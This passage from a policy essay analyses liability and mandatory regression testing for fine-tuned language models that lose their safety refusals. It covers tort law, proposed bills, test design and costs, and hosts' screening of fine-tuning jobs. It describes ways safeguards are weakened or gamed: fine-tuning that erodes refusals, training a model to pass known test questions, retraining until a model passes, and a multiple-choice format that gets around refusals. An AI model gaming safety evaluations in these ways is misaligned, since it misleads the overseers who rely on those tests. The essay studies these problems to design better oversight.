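| Clear warning, no fault found in the developer | $0 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

A paragraph of documentation could therefore save the developer $8.5 million at the family's expense, but it would prevent poisonings only if the firm acted on it.

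AI companies do become insolvent. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Operating costs seem to have been the main cause. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, according to court filings reported by Koebler in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) and relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). That is about $7 million a month, and its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. The company says that legal costs contributed, but it would have lost money even without lawsuits.

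The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that liability destroys AI start-ups, and better evidence of the risk to victims, since the filings Bot Mutiny reviewed do not settle what will happen to the lawsuits. The company had also become a customizer by then. Its chief executive told the court that it had cut costs by further training open-weight models instead of developing its own.

### The cheapest party for each job

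Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who later wrote the federal appeals court's opinion in the meat-grinder case, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. For customized models, that party varies with the job.

| Job | Cheapest party | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training that survives fine-tuning | Developer | It can spread the cost over every customer and already has the safety data |
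| Testing medical answers before release | Customizer | It has the finished model, knows the product and can consult its clinicians |
| Watching for dangerous requests after release | Whoever runs the model | It can see the requests |

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objects to applying this principle bluntly. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the firm accepts that developers can change a model more easily than users can, but warns that developers might reduce their risk by refusing whole categories of useful requests. The firm invests in AI start-ups and led Character.AI's $150 million funding round in 2023, so it has a financial interest in limiting such companies' liability. The objection is still sound, because a model that refused all questions about lethal doses would also refuse toxicologists who need to ask them.

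Calabresi's principle is also incomplete when two parties should both take care. Suppose supplying safety examples would cost the developer $5,000 and cut the yearly chance of the $10 million disaster from 3% to 2%. Testing and repair would cost the firm $20,000 and cut the chance by another percentage point. Each measure prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year, so both are worth taking.

If the firm alone is strictly liable, neither party does its safety work. The firm can lose only $1.5 million, so testing would cost it $20,000 and save it $15,000, and the developer has nothing at stake. If the developer alone is strictly liable, it spends the $5,000, but the firm has no reason to test. The developer could pay the firm to test, but can't easily check the work.

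Now suppose each company is liable only if it neglected its own job. If the developer is careful, carelessness would expose the firm to a 2% chance of losing $1.5 million, an expected loss of $30,000, so the firm spends the $20,000. If the firm is careful, carelessness would expose the developer to an expected loss of $200,000, so the developer spends the $5,000. In this example, a negligence rule leads both companies to do their jobs, provided that courts know what each job was and can tell whether the company did it.

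### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, giving a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for suing over foundation models. One reason is that negligence is flexible enough for models that people use for almost anything. Another is that it takes better account of benefits to outsiders. A developer can't charge for all the good its model does, so making it pay for all the harm could discourage useful work.

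He wants courts to expand negligence in two ways. First, victims should be able to claim for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This could help the victim of a phishing email, who has suffered no physical injury. Second, under his proposed malfunction doctrine, a victim could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect.

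The poisoned person's family would benefit, since it wouldn't have to find the flaw in the training. But the jury couldn't tell from a malfunction alone which of the two companies was careless. It would need test results from both the original and the customized model.

Ramakrishnan acknowledges that lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing risks, which is a serious problem with relying on them. A regression test showing that a model no longer refuses requests it used to refuse helps the clinic firm's engineers, but it also hurts the firm's case in court. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and calls for regulation in which government bodies or neutral experts check that developers investigate risks properly.

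Supporters of strict liability think negligence law puts too much of the burden on victims. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), model legislation from a group that campaigns for tighter AI regulation, argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. The malfunction doctrine partly answers this objection. Another objection, which the doctrine doesn't answer, is that under negligence victims bear the risk that remains when both companies take proper care. In the example, that is a 1% chance of disaster, or $100,000 of expected harm.

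Andreessen Horowitz raises the opposite objection. It wants the law to punish harmful use, and would presume that the user is liable for a model's response to a prompt unless the provider is clearly at fault. It also favours a cap on damages and several-only liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share. The presumption would leave the family in the poisoning case mainly with a claim against the poisoner.

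### The push for strict liability

The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is making creators liable for what they build. On 9 October, the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that companies should pay for damage but doesn't see that as a reason to reject regulation.

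On 30 September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would apply to both developers and operators of AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill concerns hacking, so it might apply to a customizer whose coding agent broke into a network, but not to the clinic firm.

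In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

The Future of Life Institute's bill is strict, but it applies only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The clinic firm's model was trained with about 1/140 of that. A developer that releases the weights of one of the largest models would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes that modified versions cause. Deployers and integrators would be exempt, and developers couldn't make them promise to cover the cost. The bill would therefore give customizers no new reason to preserve refusals,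 although it leaves existing negligence claims in place.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, summarizes three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source development, and it might lead AI companies to compete with their own customers. For example, a developer that had to pay for every medical customizer's mistakes might prefer to sell the medical assistant itself. On open source, Andreessen Horowitz argues that developers will stop releasing their models if they are liable for what others do with them. That would be a real loss, but if nobody upstream is liable, people harmed by a small customizer's model may go uncompensated.

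### Is a customizer a developer?

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes what a model will do, what risks it carries and where it can safely be used, and argues that liability should follow control over those changes. Customizers would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, be separately liable for their data, disclose risks and keep records. Courts would use an objective standard to judge whether a customizer should have foreseen a new capability, so the clinic firm couldn't avoid liability by showing that it honestly didn't know its model had lost refusals.

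There seems to be no published reply to Zhang yet. The proposal fits the evidence that a little training can greatly change a model, and its records would help courts compare the two models. But it is hard to say who has control in hosted fine-tuning, where the customizer chooses the data and the developer runs the training. If the rule shifted liability entirely to customizers, it would also leave victims relying on the companies least able to pay.

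The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a Senate bill from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, comes closest to treating a modifier as a developer. It defines "developer" to include anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies an AI system, and it makes a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer makes a substantial modification. However, a change isn't substantial if the original developer authorized it or could reasonably have anticipated it, so most fine-tuning through a developer's own service would not count.

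The clinic firm would probably be a developer anyway, because it designed the assistant. The exception matters more to a hospital that buys a finished assistant and fine-tunes it with the seller's permission. The hospital wouldn't become a developer, and the seller couldn't blame a substantial modification. A seller might respond by authorizing only versions that pass a safety test. A hospital that released a failed version would then take on the liability.

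Three other provisions would affect who pays when a customized model loses its refusals. A change that only reduces risk isn't a substantial modification, so a company could restore a model's refusals without taking on new liability. Developers couldn't unreasonably limit their liability in contracts with deployers, so the liability caps in their current terms might not be enforceable. And if a developer is insolvent, the deployer can be liable in its place, so a clinic could have to pay for the software firm's carelessness. That would give the clinic a strong reason to ask for test results before buying.

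The bill's supporters include the trial lawyers' association and a law centre that represents victims of social media, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Both have clients who would gain from the bill, and lawyers earn fees from such cases. Another 2025 Senate bill, the RISE Act, would do nearly the opposite by giving developers conditional immunity for errors when professionals such as doctors use their AI to serve clients.

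### State laws on frontier models

California and New York regulate the largest developers directly, but their laws hardly affect customizers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Fine-tuning counts towards that total, but the law counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing itself. The clinic firm's fine-tuning used about 200 million times less. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The version the legislature had passed also covered some models distilled from frontier models, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

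SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with customization more directly. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of the result. The computing threshold was 30% of the amount that brought a model under the bill, close to the European Commission's one-third rule. For smaller modifications, the original developer would have kept a duty to take reasonable care that modified versions didn't cause catastrophes, whereas the European rule makes no one in particular responsible for a small customizer's changes.

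## Would a mandatory regression test work, and who would pay for it?

If the clinic firm's assistant helps a poisoner, a court will want to know whether the original model would have refused. The firm could find out before selling the assistant by running a regression test, which puts the same dangerous requests to the original and customized models. Usually no law requires a small customizer to run one, and a firm that fears the result could be used against it in court has a reason not to. A mandatory test would remove that choice. Nakao and Takemoto already argue that safety evaluation should be a compulsory part of developing medical models.

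### What the rule would have to specify

Both models would get the same requests, system prompt and sampling settings, and the same grader would mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The settings should match those of the finished product.

The rule also needs to allow some drop in safety scores, because even an unchanged model rarely gets the same score twice. Suppose it lets the share of unsafe answers rise by two percentage points. In the medical test by Li and colleagues, even the safer of the two medical versions of Llama would fail, because its share rose from 1.6% to 4.8%. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers 20.7% of the time. A firm that customized Qwen without raising that rate would pass, although its product would give unsafe answers more than four times as often as the Llama version that failed. The rule therefore also needs a ceiling on the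 share of unsafe answers, although a ceiling that applies only to customizers can tempt developers to do less safety work.

A test that asks only general questions can miss the most important safety losses. *SafeTune* describes a credit-risk assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On adversarial requests about fair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that used attributes such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A lender's test would need to include questions about lending, and the clinic firm's, questions about medicines.

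The test should also include harmless requests that sound alarming. Fraser and colleagues point out that a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless.

A toxicology company that wants its model to stop refusing certain requests could file a list of them before training, with its reasons and intended users, and the test would exclude those requests. If the company could file the list after training, it could call every failure intentional.

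A public standards body could write the test's general questions, and the regulator for each field could add specialized ones. The customizer would run the test or hire a laboratory to do it, then send the results to the regulator, the developer and any business customer that asked. If a model failed, the customizer would have to repair and retest it before selling it, and the regulator could fine firms that didn't comply.

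Developers would have to permit the testing. While Fraser and colleagues were testing fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. Ten test questions about promoting political beliefs almost certainly caused the flag, and the researchers then dropped those questions.

The EU already has a relative safety test for the most capable models. Its voluntary code of practice expects outside evaluators to examine these models, but a developer can claim an exemption by showing that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The comparison covers benchmark scores and features such as architecture. According to the entry, this information is typically available only for models from the same provider, so most customizers would need the developer's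 help to make the comparison.

### How much the scores move

Fraser and colleagues' experiments training Llama and Mistral models on Alpaca and Dolly also show how much safety scores vary. The team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model in training, after each of five passes through 14,624 examples. They repeated every run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in training such as the order of the examples. Including the runs on Llama's own answers, this produced 150 checkpoints.

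| What varied | Effect on the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Random seed | From 73% to 82% in the worst case, Llama after four passes over Dolly |
| Temperature, raised from 0 to 0.7 | Higher on average for Llama, no clear effect for Mistral |
| Number of passes | Rose further or stayed at the raised level |
| Repeating the test on one model | Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals |

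Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token.

The test examines only the model that the firm means to sell, so a nine-point spread between seeds undermines a two-point limit only if the firm retrains. Retraining can be cheap. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly. A firm that failed could therefore keep retraining until a version passed. If the test catches a bad model 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of three bad versions passes is 49%. The rule could require two passes in a row after a failure, which a bad model would achieve only 4% of the time.

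Single answers are also unreliable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models at four temperatures with five seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refused, partly answered or answered) across temperatures and seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. If a model answers a dangerous request one time in ten, a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer.

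The choice of questions and grader can reverse a regression test's result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. It became safer on one set of questions and less safe on another. They also trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. The training had made the model less likely to answer in sentences, and many of the answers counted as harmful were single letters that the grading model misread.

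Their findings on training length differ from those of Fraser and colleagues. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then improved, though not in the smallest model. Nobody has explained the recovery, so it is sensible to test the final version rather than infer its safety from an earlier one.

A law would therefore have to specify the questions and the grader in advance, or firms would choose whichever combination gave them the best scores. It should also require people to check doubtful grades.

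### How many questions it takes

If the original model gives harmful answers to a share $p_1$ of requests and the customized model to a share $p_2$, the number of requests each model needs is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 2% to 5%, the bracket is 0.0671 and the denominator is 0.0009, so $n$ is about 585.

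| Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, customized | Requests per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | about 3,820 |
| 2% | 5% | about 585 |
| 2% | 10% | about 135 |
| 20% | 23% | about 2,940 |

A few dozen requests would expose a model that had lost most of its refusals, but smaller losses are expensive to find, especially when the original model was already bad at refusing harmful requests.

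The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. But both models answer the same requests, so the test can compare their answers in pairs and count only the requests where one model fails and the other passes. If the customized model fails every request that the original failed, about 260 requests are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 5%. If their failures overlap no more than they would by chance, pairing the answers doesn't reduce the number of requests needed.

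A test large enough to detect a change may also be too small to prove that the change stays within a limit. With 585 requests, a measured rise from 2% to 5% has a margin of error of about 2.1 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from 0.9 to 5.1 points. If the limit is two points, the firm passes when the regulator has to prove that the rise exceeds it, but fails when the firm has to prove that it doesn't. Putting the burden of proof on the regulator therefore rewards firms for running tests too small to prove anything. Putting it on the firm gives the firm a reason to pay for a proper test, because even a model whose harmful-answer rate had stayed at 2% would need about 770 requests for an 80% chance of passing.

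### What it would cost

Suppose the clinic firm tests both models on 800 general requests, 300 medical ones and 100 harmless ones, and collects five answers per request from each model. That makes 12,000 answers. At the prices used earlier for labels, processors and a clinician's time, the bill is roughly as follows.

| Item | First test | Each later test |
|---|---|---|
| Running both models | $10 | $10 |
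| AI grading at one cent an answer | $120 | $120 |
| Clinician writes 300 requests, six minutes each | $3,000 | $0 |
| Clinician checks 200 doubtful grades at $5 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $4,130 | $1,130 |

Testing four versions a year would cost $7,520, not including engineers' pay. A laboratory would charge more, but there seem to be no published prices for this kind of audit.

A test of 300 medical requests is too small to catch a modest loss of safety behaviour. It would reliably detect a rise in failures from 2% to about 6.6%, but not a smaller one. Writing 500 more requests would cost the firm $5,000. If a regulator or developer wrote all 800 once, for $8,000, and 100 medical software firms used them and split the cost, each would pay $80.

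A failed test costs more, because the firm then has to repair the model. In *SafeTune*, fine-tuning a Llama-3.2-3B model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors cut its refusal rate on a standard test from 87.0% to 57.5%. Selectively merging its weights with those of safer versions took 4.3 seconds and raised the rate to 72.0%, with no loss of medical accuracy. That was still 15 points below the original rate, so the model would fail again under a two-point limit and need slower, more expensive work.

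### Tracing a fault to the developer or the customizer

Hacker and Holweg propose testing in two parts. The developer tests the original model under general conditions with standard benchmarks and publishes the results. The customizer tests its own version in the setting where people will use it. Someone also keeps a copy of the original so that, after an accident, an investigator can send both models the same request many times. In one of their examples, a chatbot that assesses car insurance applicants discriminates against some of them. If the original model discriminates too, the developer is responsible. If only the modified model does, the problem lies in the customizer's data.

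The comparison is impossible if the original model is no longer available, for instance because a host has retired it. Hacker and Holweg therefore suggest a voluntary repository where developers deposit reference copies. If a developer deposited nothing, a court would presume that its model was at fault. The developer could rebut this with documentation or by showing evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that the presumption would need new legislation.

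This method can assign developers too little of the blame. *SafeTune* applied one training recipe to several models. After training on computer code, the average refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 78.1% to 13.6%, while that of Qwen3-4B fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Both models mostly refused before training, so under this method the Llama customizer would take the blame for the drop, even though the same training caused almost no drop in Qwen.

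A developer could run its own regression test by fine-tuning its model on a few harmless datasets and publishing how much safety behaviour the model lost with each. Customizers could then choose models that lose less, and courts could see whether a customized model had lost more than normal.

### Three places to put the duty

Williams and colleagues compare three routes for policymakers, and a regression test could fit into any of them.

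| Route | What it could require | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on customizers | Registration, testing, incident reports | Regulators can act directly against a risky model | Thousands of firms, some unable to find or fix the problem |
| Rules on developers | Testing likely modifications, vetting customers, restricting fine-tuning | Fewer companies, with more money and expertise | Many measures don't work for open weights, and developers may block useful changes |
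| Guidance and tort law | Published good practice, a clearer duty of care | Adds no new regulatory duties | Firms may ignore guidance, and victims struggle to prove fault |

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance at the very least. They say any government rules for foundation models should require developers to account for likely modifications. They would regulate customizers only if monitoring showed that this was necessary. A customizer would then have duties if it changed a regulated model and either knowingly weakened the safeguards or had other reason to think the risk had become unacceptable. It would have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it.

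This caution is reasonable, because many customizers do nothing dangerous. But a trigger based on what the customizer knows could discourage testing, since the clinic firm doesn't know that its model's refusals have weakened until it tests them. Waiting for evidence of harm has a similar problem, because without before-and-after tests it will stay hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Williams and colleagues find few verified cases in which a customizer caused concrete harm, and suggest that this difficulty may be the reason.

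Other industries have rules for changes to a supplier's product. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, and must test how the new part affects the whole aircraft. An extensive redesign may need a new certificate. The maker of a generic medicine must show that it is equivalent to the original. In Europe, a company that changes an approved medicine can make minor changes with a notification but needs approval first for major ones. In each case, whoever makes the change has to produce the evidence.

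Chemical and food law puts more of the work on suppliers. European sellers of chemicals that can be made into explosives must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and must report suspicious transactions. American makers of food additives must tell food producers how to use them safely. European food businesses must be able to identify their suppliers and customers.

Generic medicines are the closest parallel to a regression test, because the generic's maker relies on the original manufacturer's safety work and proves only that its version is equivalent. Aircraft are a weaker parallel because few companies redesign an airliner's wings, whereas anyone with $20 can fine-tune a model, so approving every change in advance would be far too slow. Europe's distinction between minor and major changes to medicines would help only if regulators could tell which fine-tuning was minor, and they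 can't reliably tell from the size or subject of the training data.

### Training to the test

If the test questions are public, a customizer can train its model to refuse those questions and little else. Keeping some of them secret helps, but a firm that runs the model on its own servers will see every question in its logs. A laboratory could instead run the model on its own machines, or draw 600 questions at random from a pool of 10,000, so that each test reveals only 6% of the pool. A firm that trained on thousands of varied dangerous requests to beat such a test would be doing something close to safety training.

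### Small firms and risk tiers

Williams and colleagues warn that compliance costs burden start-ups most and could concentrate the market. Hacker and Holweg would let small firms use templates, codes of conduct and a simpler review. But a small firm's medical assistant is no safer than a large firm's, and Williams and colleagues also call company size a poor proxy for risk.

Tiers based on the product's use would be better. A tool that sorts a company's invoices might need only an automated check of 135 requests, which costs less than $10 and has an 80% chance of catching a rise from 2% to 10%. An assistant that advises patients would need the full test. Exempting firms by the subject of their training data would be risky, because in the *SafeTune* experiments mathematics did little damage, but the damage from code ranged from almost none to a great deal.

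### Too many customizers to police

Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of other models. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organizations to over 18,000 during 2023. No regulator could examine all these models, but it could require testing only for products sold for sensitive uses and inspect a sample.

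Sampling is less effective at deterring small firms because they can't pay large fines. If the regulator inspects 2% of them each year, a firm that saves $40,000 by skipping retention work gains on average unless the fine is above $2 million. The clinic firm has only $1.5 million, so the regulator would have to inspect at least 2.7% of such firms to deter them, even if it fined them everything they had. Business customers could do much of the checking more cheaply. If clinics may buy only assistants with a valid test report, a firm that skips the test loses sales even if the regulator never inspects it.

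### What a test still misses

Testing a model with single questions won't show how it behaves in a long conversation. When Liu and colleagues tested models over three turns, several medical models scored below 4 out of 10 by the third turn. Counting refusals also gives little information about how harmful the other answers are. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning Mistral on Dolly made its answers to hate-speech requests more toxic, while Llama fulfilled more of those requests with little change in toxicity.

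Questions written for the product solve part of the problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety questions in the format the model was trained to use, so a multiple-choice model would get multiple-choice questions. They cite work by Chen and colleagues (2026) showing that the multiple-choice format can itself get around refusals. But a customizer that writes its own questions may choose easy ones, and a developer rarely knows enough about clinics to write good ones. A health regulator could add dangerous requests that clinicians have seen to the developer's general questions.

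### Who bears the fee

The company that pays for the test can often pass some of the cost on. If the clinic firm spends $7,520 a year and has 200 clinics, an extra $38 a year from each covers the cost. A firm with five clinics would need $1,504 from each and might leave the market.

| Design | Who pays first | Who probably bears the cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customizer tests its own model | Customizer | Customizer and its clinics | Careless or flattering grading |
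| Customizer hires a laboratory | Customizer | Customizer and its clinics, at a higher price | Lenient laboratories win repeat business |
| Developer supplies questions and the original's scores | Both companies | All the developer's customers, with the customizer paying for its own run | Developer chooses questions that suit its model |
| Developer runs the whole test | Developer | All its customers, including those that never fine-tune | Test misses the product's context |
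| Public body writes and runs the test | Taxpayers, or the industry through a levy | The same groups | Questions become outdated |

A regulator could deal with lenient laboratories by assigning a laboratory to each firm and setting the fee. Test questions are the best candidate for shared funding, because writing them is the largest expense in the first test and other firms can reuse them at almost no extra cost. The case for sharing the cost of retests is weaker, because if a developer or the public paid for every attempt, a careless customizer could submit one bad model after another for free. Subsidizing the first test and charging the customizer in full for each retest would leave more of the cost with firms whose models fail.

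## What changes when customization happens only on the developer's servers?

Enforcing a safety test is hard when thousands of customizers train models on their own machines. Hosted fine-tuning makes it easier because every customized model sits on the host's servers before anyone can use it. OpenAI and Microsoft already test models at that point. The clinic firm could leave part of the retention work to such a host, but it would depend on the host to keep its model running.

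### A hosted job from upload to use

The firm first uploads its old messages and approved replies. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an automatic check then looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure. The clinic firm's data could fail for innocent reasons, since patients write to clinics about overdoses and suicidal thoughts.

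If the data passes, training takes minutes to hours. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data among the settings customers can choose. Kim and colleagues blamed poor choices of such settings for much of the safety loss in fine-tuning, so a customer can still weaken a model's safety behaviour considerably when training runs on a host's servers.

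The host then tests the finished model. Microsoft simulates a conversation with it and looks for harmful answers in the same four categories. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including instructions for self-harm, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, and "illicit" content (help with illegal acts). If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories to fix. OpenAI's longer list probably covers more of the harms that fine-tuning can cause. A phishing email, for example, would count as illicit content but fits none of Microsoft's four categories.

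Both companies set limits on harmful answers, but neither describes comparing the customized model with the original. A model that started far below the limit could therefore lose much of its safety behaviour and still pass. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests. A clinic assistant would need them because a general test contains few questions about medicines.

If the model passes, the customer can deploy it, and the host can keep filtering requests and answers. Stanford HAI found that customers can evade screening.

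### Which costs move to the host

| Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Screening the data and testing the model | Host, which can recover the cost from all its customers |
| Training a model that passes | Customer |
| Training a model that Microsoft's checks block | Microsoft |
| Cleaning rejected data or repairing a blocked model | Customer |
| Testing with questions about the product | Customer |
| Keeping the model available | Customer |
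| Live requests that Microsoft's filters block | Customer |

Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails because of harmful training data, or for a training run whose finished model fails the safety test. Customers who cancel a job themselves may get less back. Together AI, a specialist fine-tuning service, charges for every training step completed before the customer cancels, according to its *Understanding refunds when canceling fine-tuning jobs* (2025).

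Training is often a small part of the bill. Microsoft charges by the hour for each fine-tuned OpenAI model that a customer keeps available, even if nobody uses it. In *Hosting Costs?*, Truong-Jones (2025), a customer, asked about a rate of $1.70 an hour for a version of GPT-4o. That is almost $15,000 a year, whereas Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini for less than $40 a run. When a filter blocks a live request, Microsoft bills the customer for both the safety check and the model's work. A customer whose assistant receives many dangerous requests therefore pays for part of the monitoring.

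Microsoft refunds customers for versions that fail, so a careless customer can keep retraining at Microsoft's expense until one passes. Refunding only the first failure would limit this.

Microsoft records only whether the model is deployable and doesn't store training data as part of the test. This protects patients' messages, but if the assistant later helped a poisoner, a court would learn that the model had passed but not by what margin.

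### False blocks

Developers on the companies' forums describe blocks that they consider mistaken. These individual reports don't show how common mistaken blocks are, because people whose jobs went smoothly have little reason to post.

In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer writes that a model trained on a dataset for planning data analysis passed OpenAI's test, but a later model trained on the same data with the same settings and random seed failed. A reply on the forum said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests that the fault was in the test.

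In other cases, the safety test didn't finish. *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, posted in February 2026, describes a version of GPT-4.1 mini that trained in 47 minutes. The safety test then failed three times because of an internal error, so the whole job failed. Several other people reported the same error with unrelated data. In May, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* described three runs that failed the same way, on two different base models. When a customer in the thread *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* asked for details of a fix, the person who had announced it had no more information to share.

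In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer called thomas11 describes a $500 job that OpenAI blocked for "harassment". The training data taught a specialised programming language and, by the customer's account, contained no negative words. The customer later learned from OpenAI's automated support that there had been no charge, but new jobs were then stuck at the file-checking stage for a week.

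OpenAI tests the finished model, and training on harmless data can weaken refusals, so the model may have begun to produce harassment even if the customer's data was clean. The customer can't tell whether this block was a mistake without seeing the answers that failed.

Blocks based on the data itself are easier to dispute. The developer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had checked every example with OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing, and had already used the dataset to train GPT-3.5. OpenAI still rejected the dataset as unsafe for GPT-4.1. Cohen (2024) describes a similar problem with Microsoft in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, involving data that included film and television dialogue. Cohen complained that Microsoft's message didn't identify the rows to remove.

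Some products need to be trained on alarming examples. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) describes trying to train a classifier on data that included violent content. Microsoft had allowed Ayala's organization to change the filters on models in use, but Microsoft's check of the training data still stopped the job. Customers can't change the thresholds for these checks.

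Data screening may even make it harder to preserve safety behaviour. The cheapest way to preserve refusals is to add harmful requests paired with safe replies to the training data, but a forum user in the February thread warned that OpenAI's initial scan can reject files that contain such examples. If that's right, the host should add the examples itself after screening the customer's data.

The refund covers little of what a false block costs the customer. In the earlier example, a week's delay costs the clinic firm $5,000, but the refund is just the $40 training fee. The host loses only that fee, so it has much less reason than its customers to fix a test that blocks good models.

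Suppose a host tests 1,000 customized models a year, of which 100 are unsafe. If the test catches 80% of the unsafe models and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones, it blocks 80 unsafe models and 45 safe ones. At $5,000 each, the false blocks cost customers $225,000. The test is worth that cost if the unsafe models it catches would each have caused, on average, more than about $2,800 of harm. An unsafe medical assistant could easily cause more harm than that, but an unsafe tool for sorting invoices might not, which is a reason to vary the test's threshold by product.

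### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to customers in August 2024, according to its launch post, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). Less than two years later, it began closing its whole fine-tuning service. The dates below come from OpenAI's list of retirements.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
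| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can start a new training job |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini shut down, along with every fine-tuned version of them |

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning. Two customers proposed other reasons, without offering evidence. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one suggested that OpenAI wanted to save money, and in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another suspected a shortage of processors.

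The last two dates are eight days apart, so a customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use it for about a week. OpenAI announced the January shutdown of these models on 14 October, three months ahead. Its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months, except where safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Some customers may be able to keep a model running longer by negotiating with OpenAI's sales team to buy dedicated capacity.

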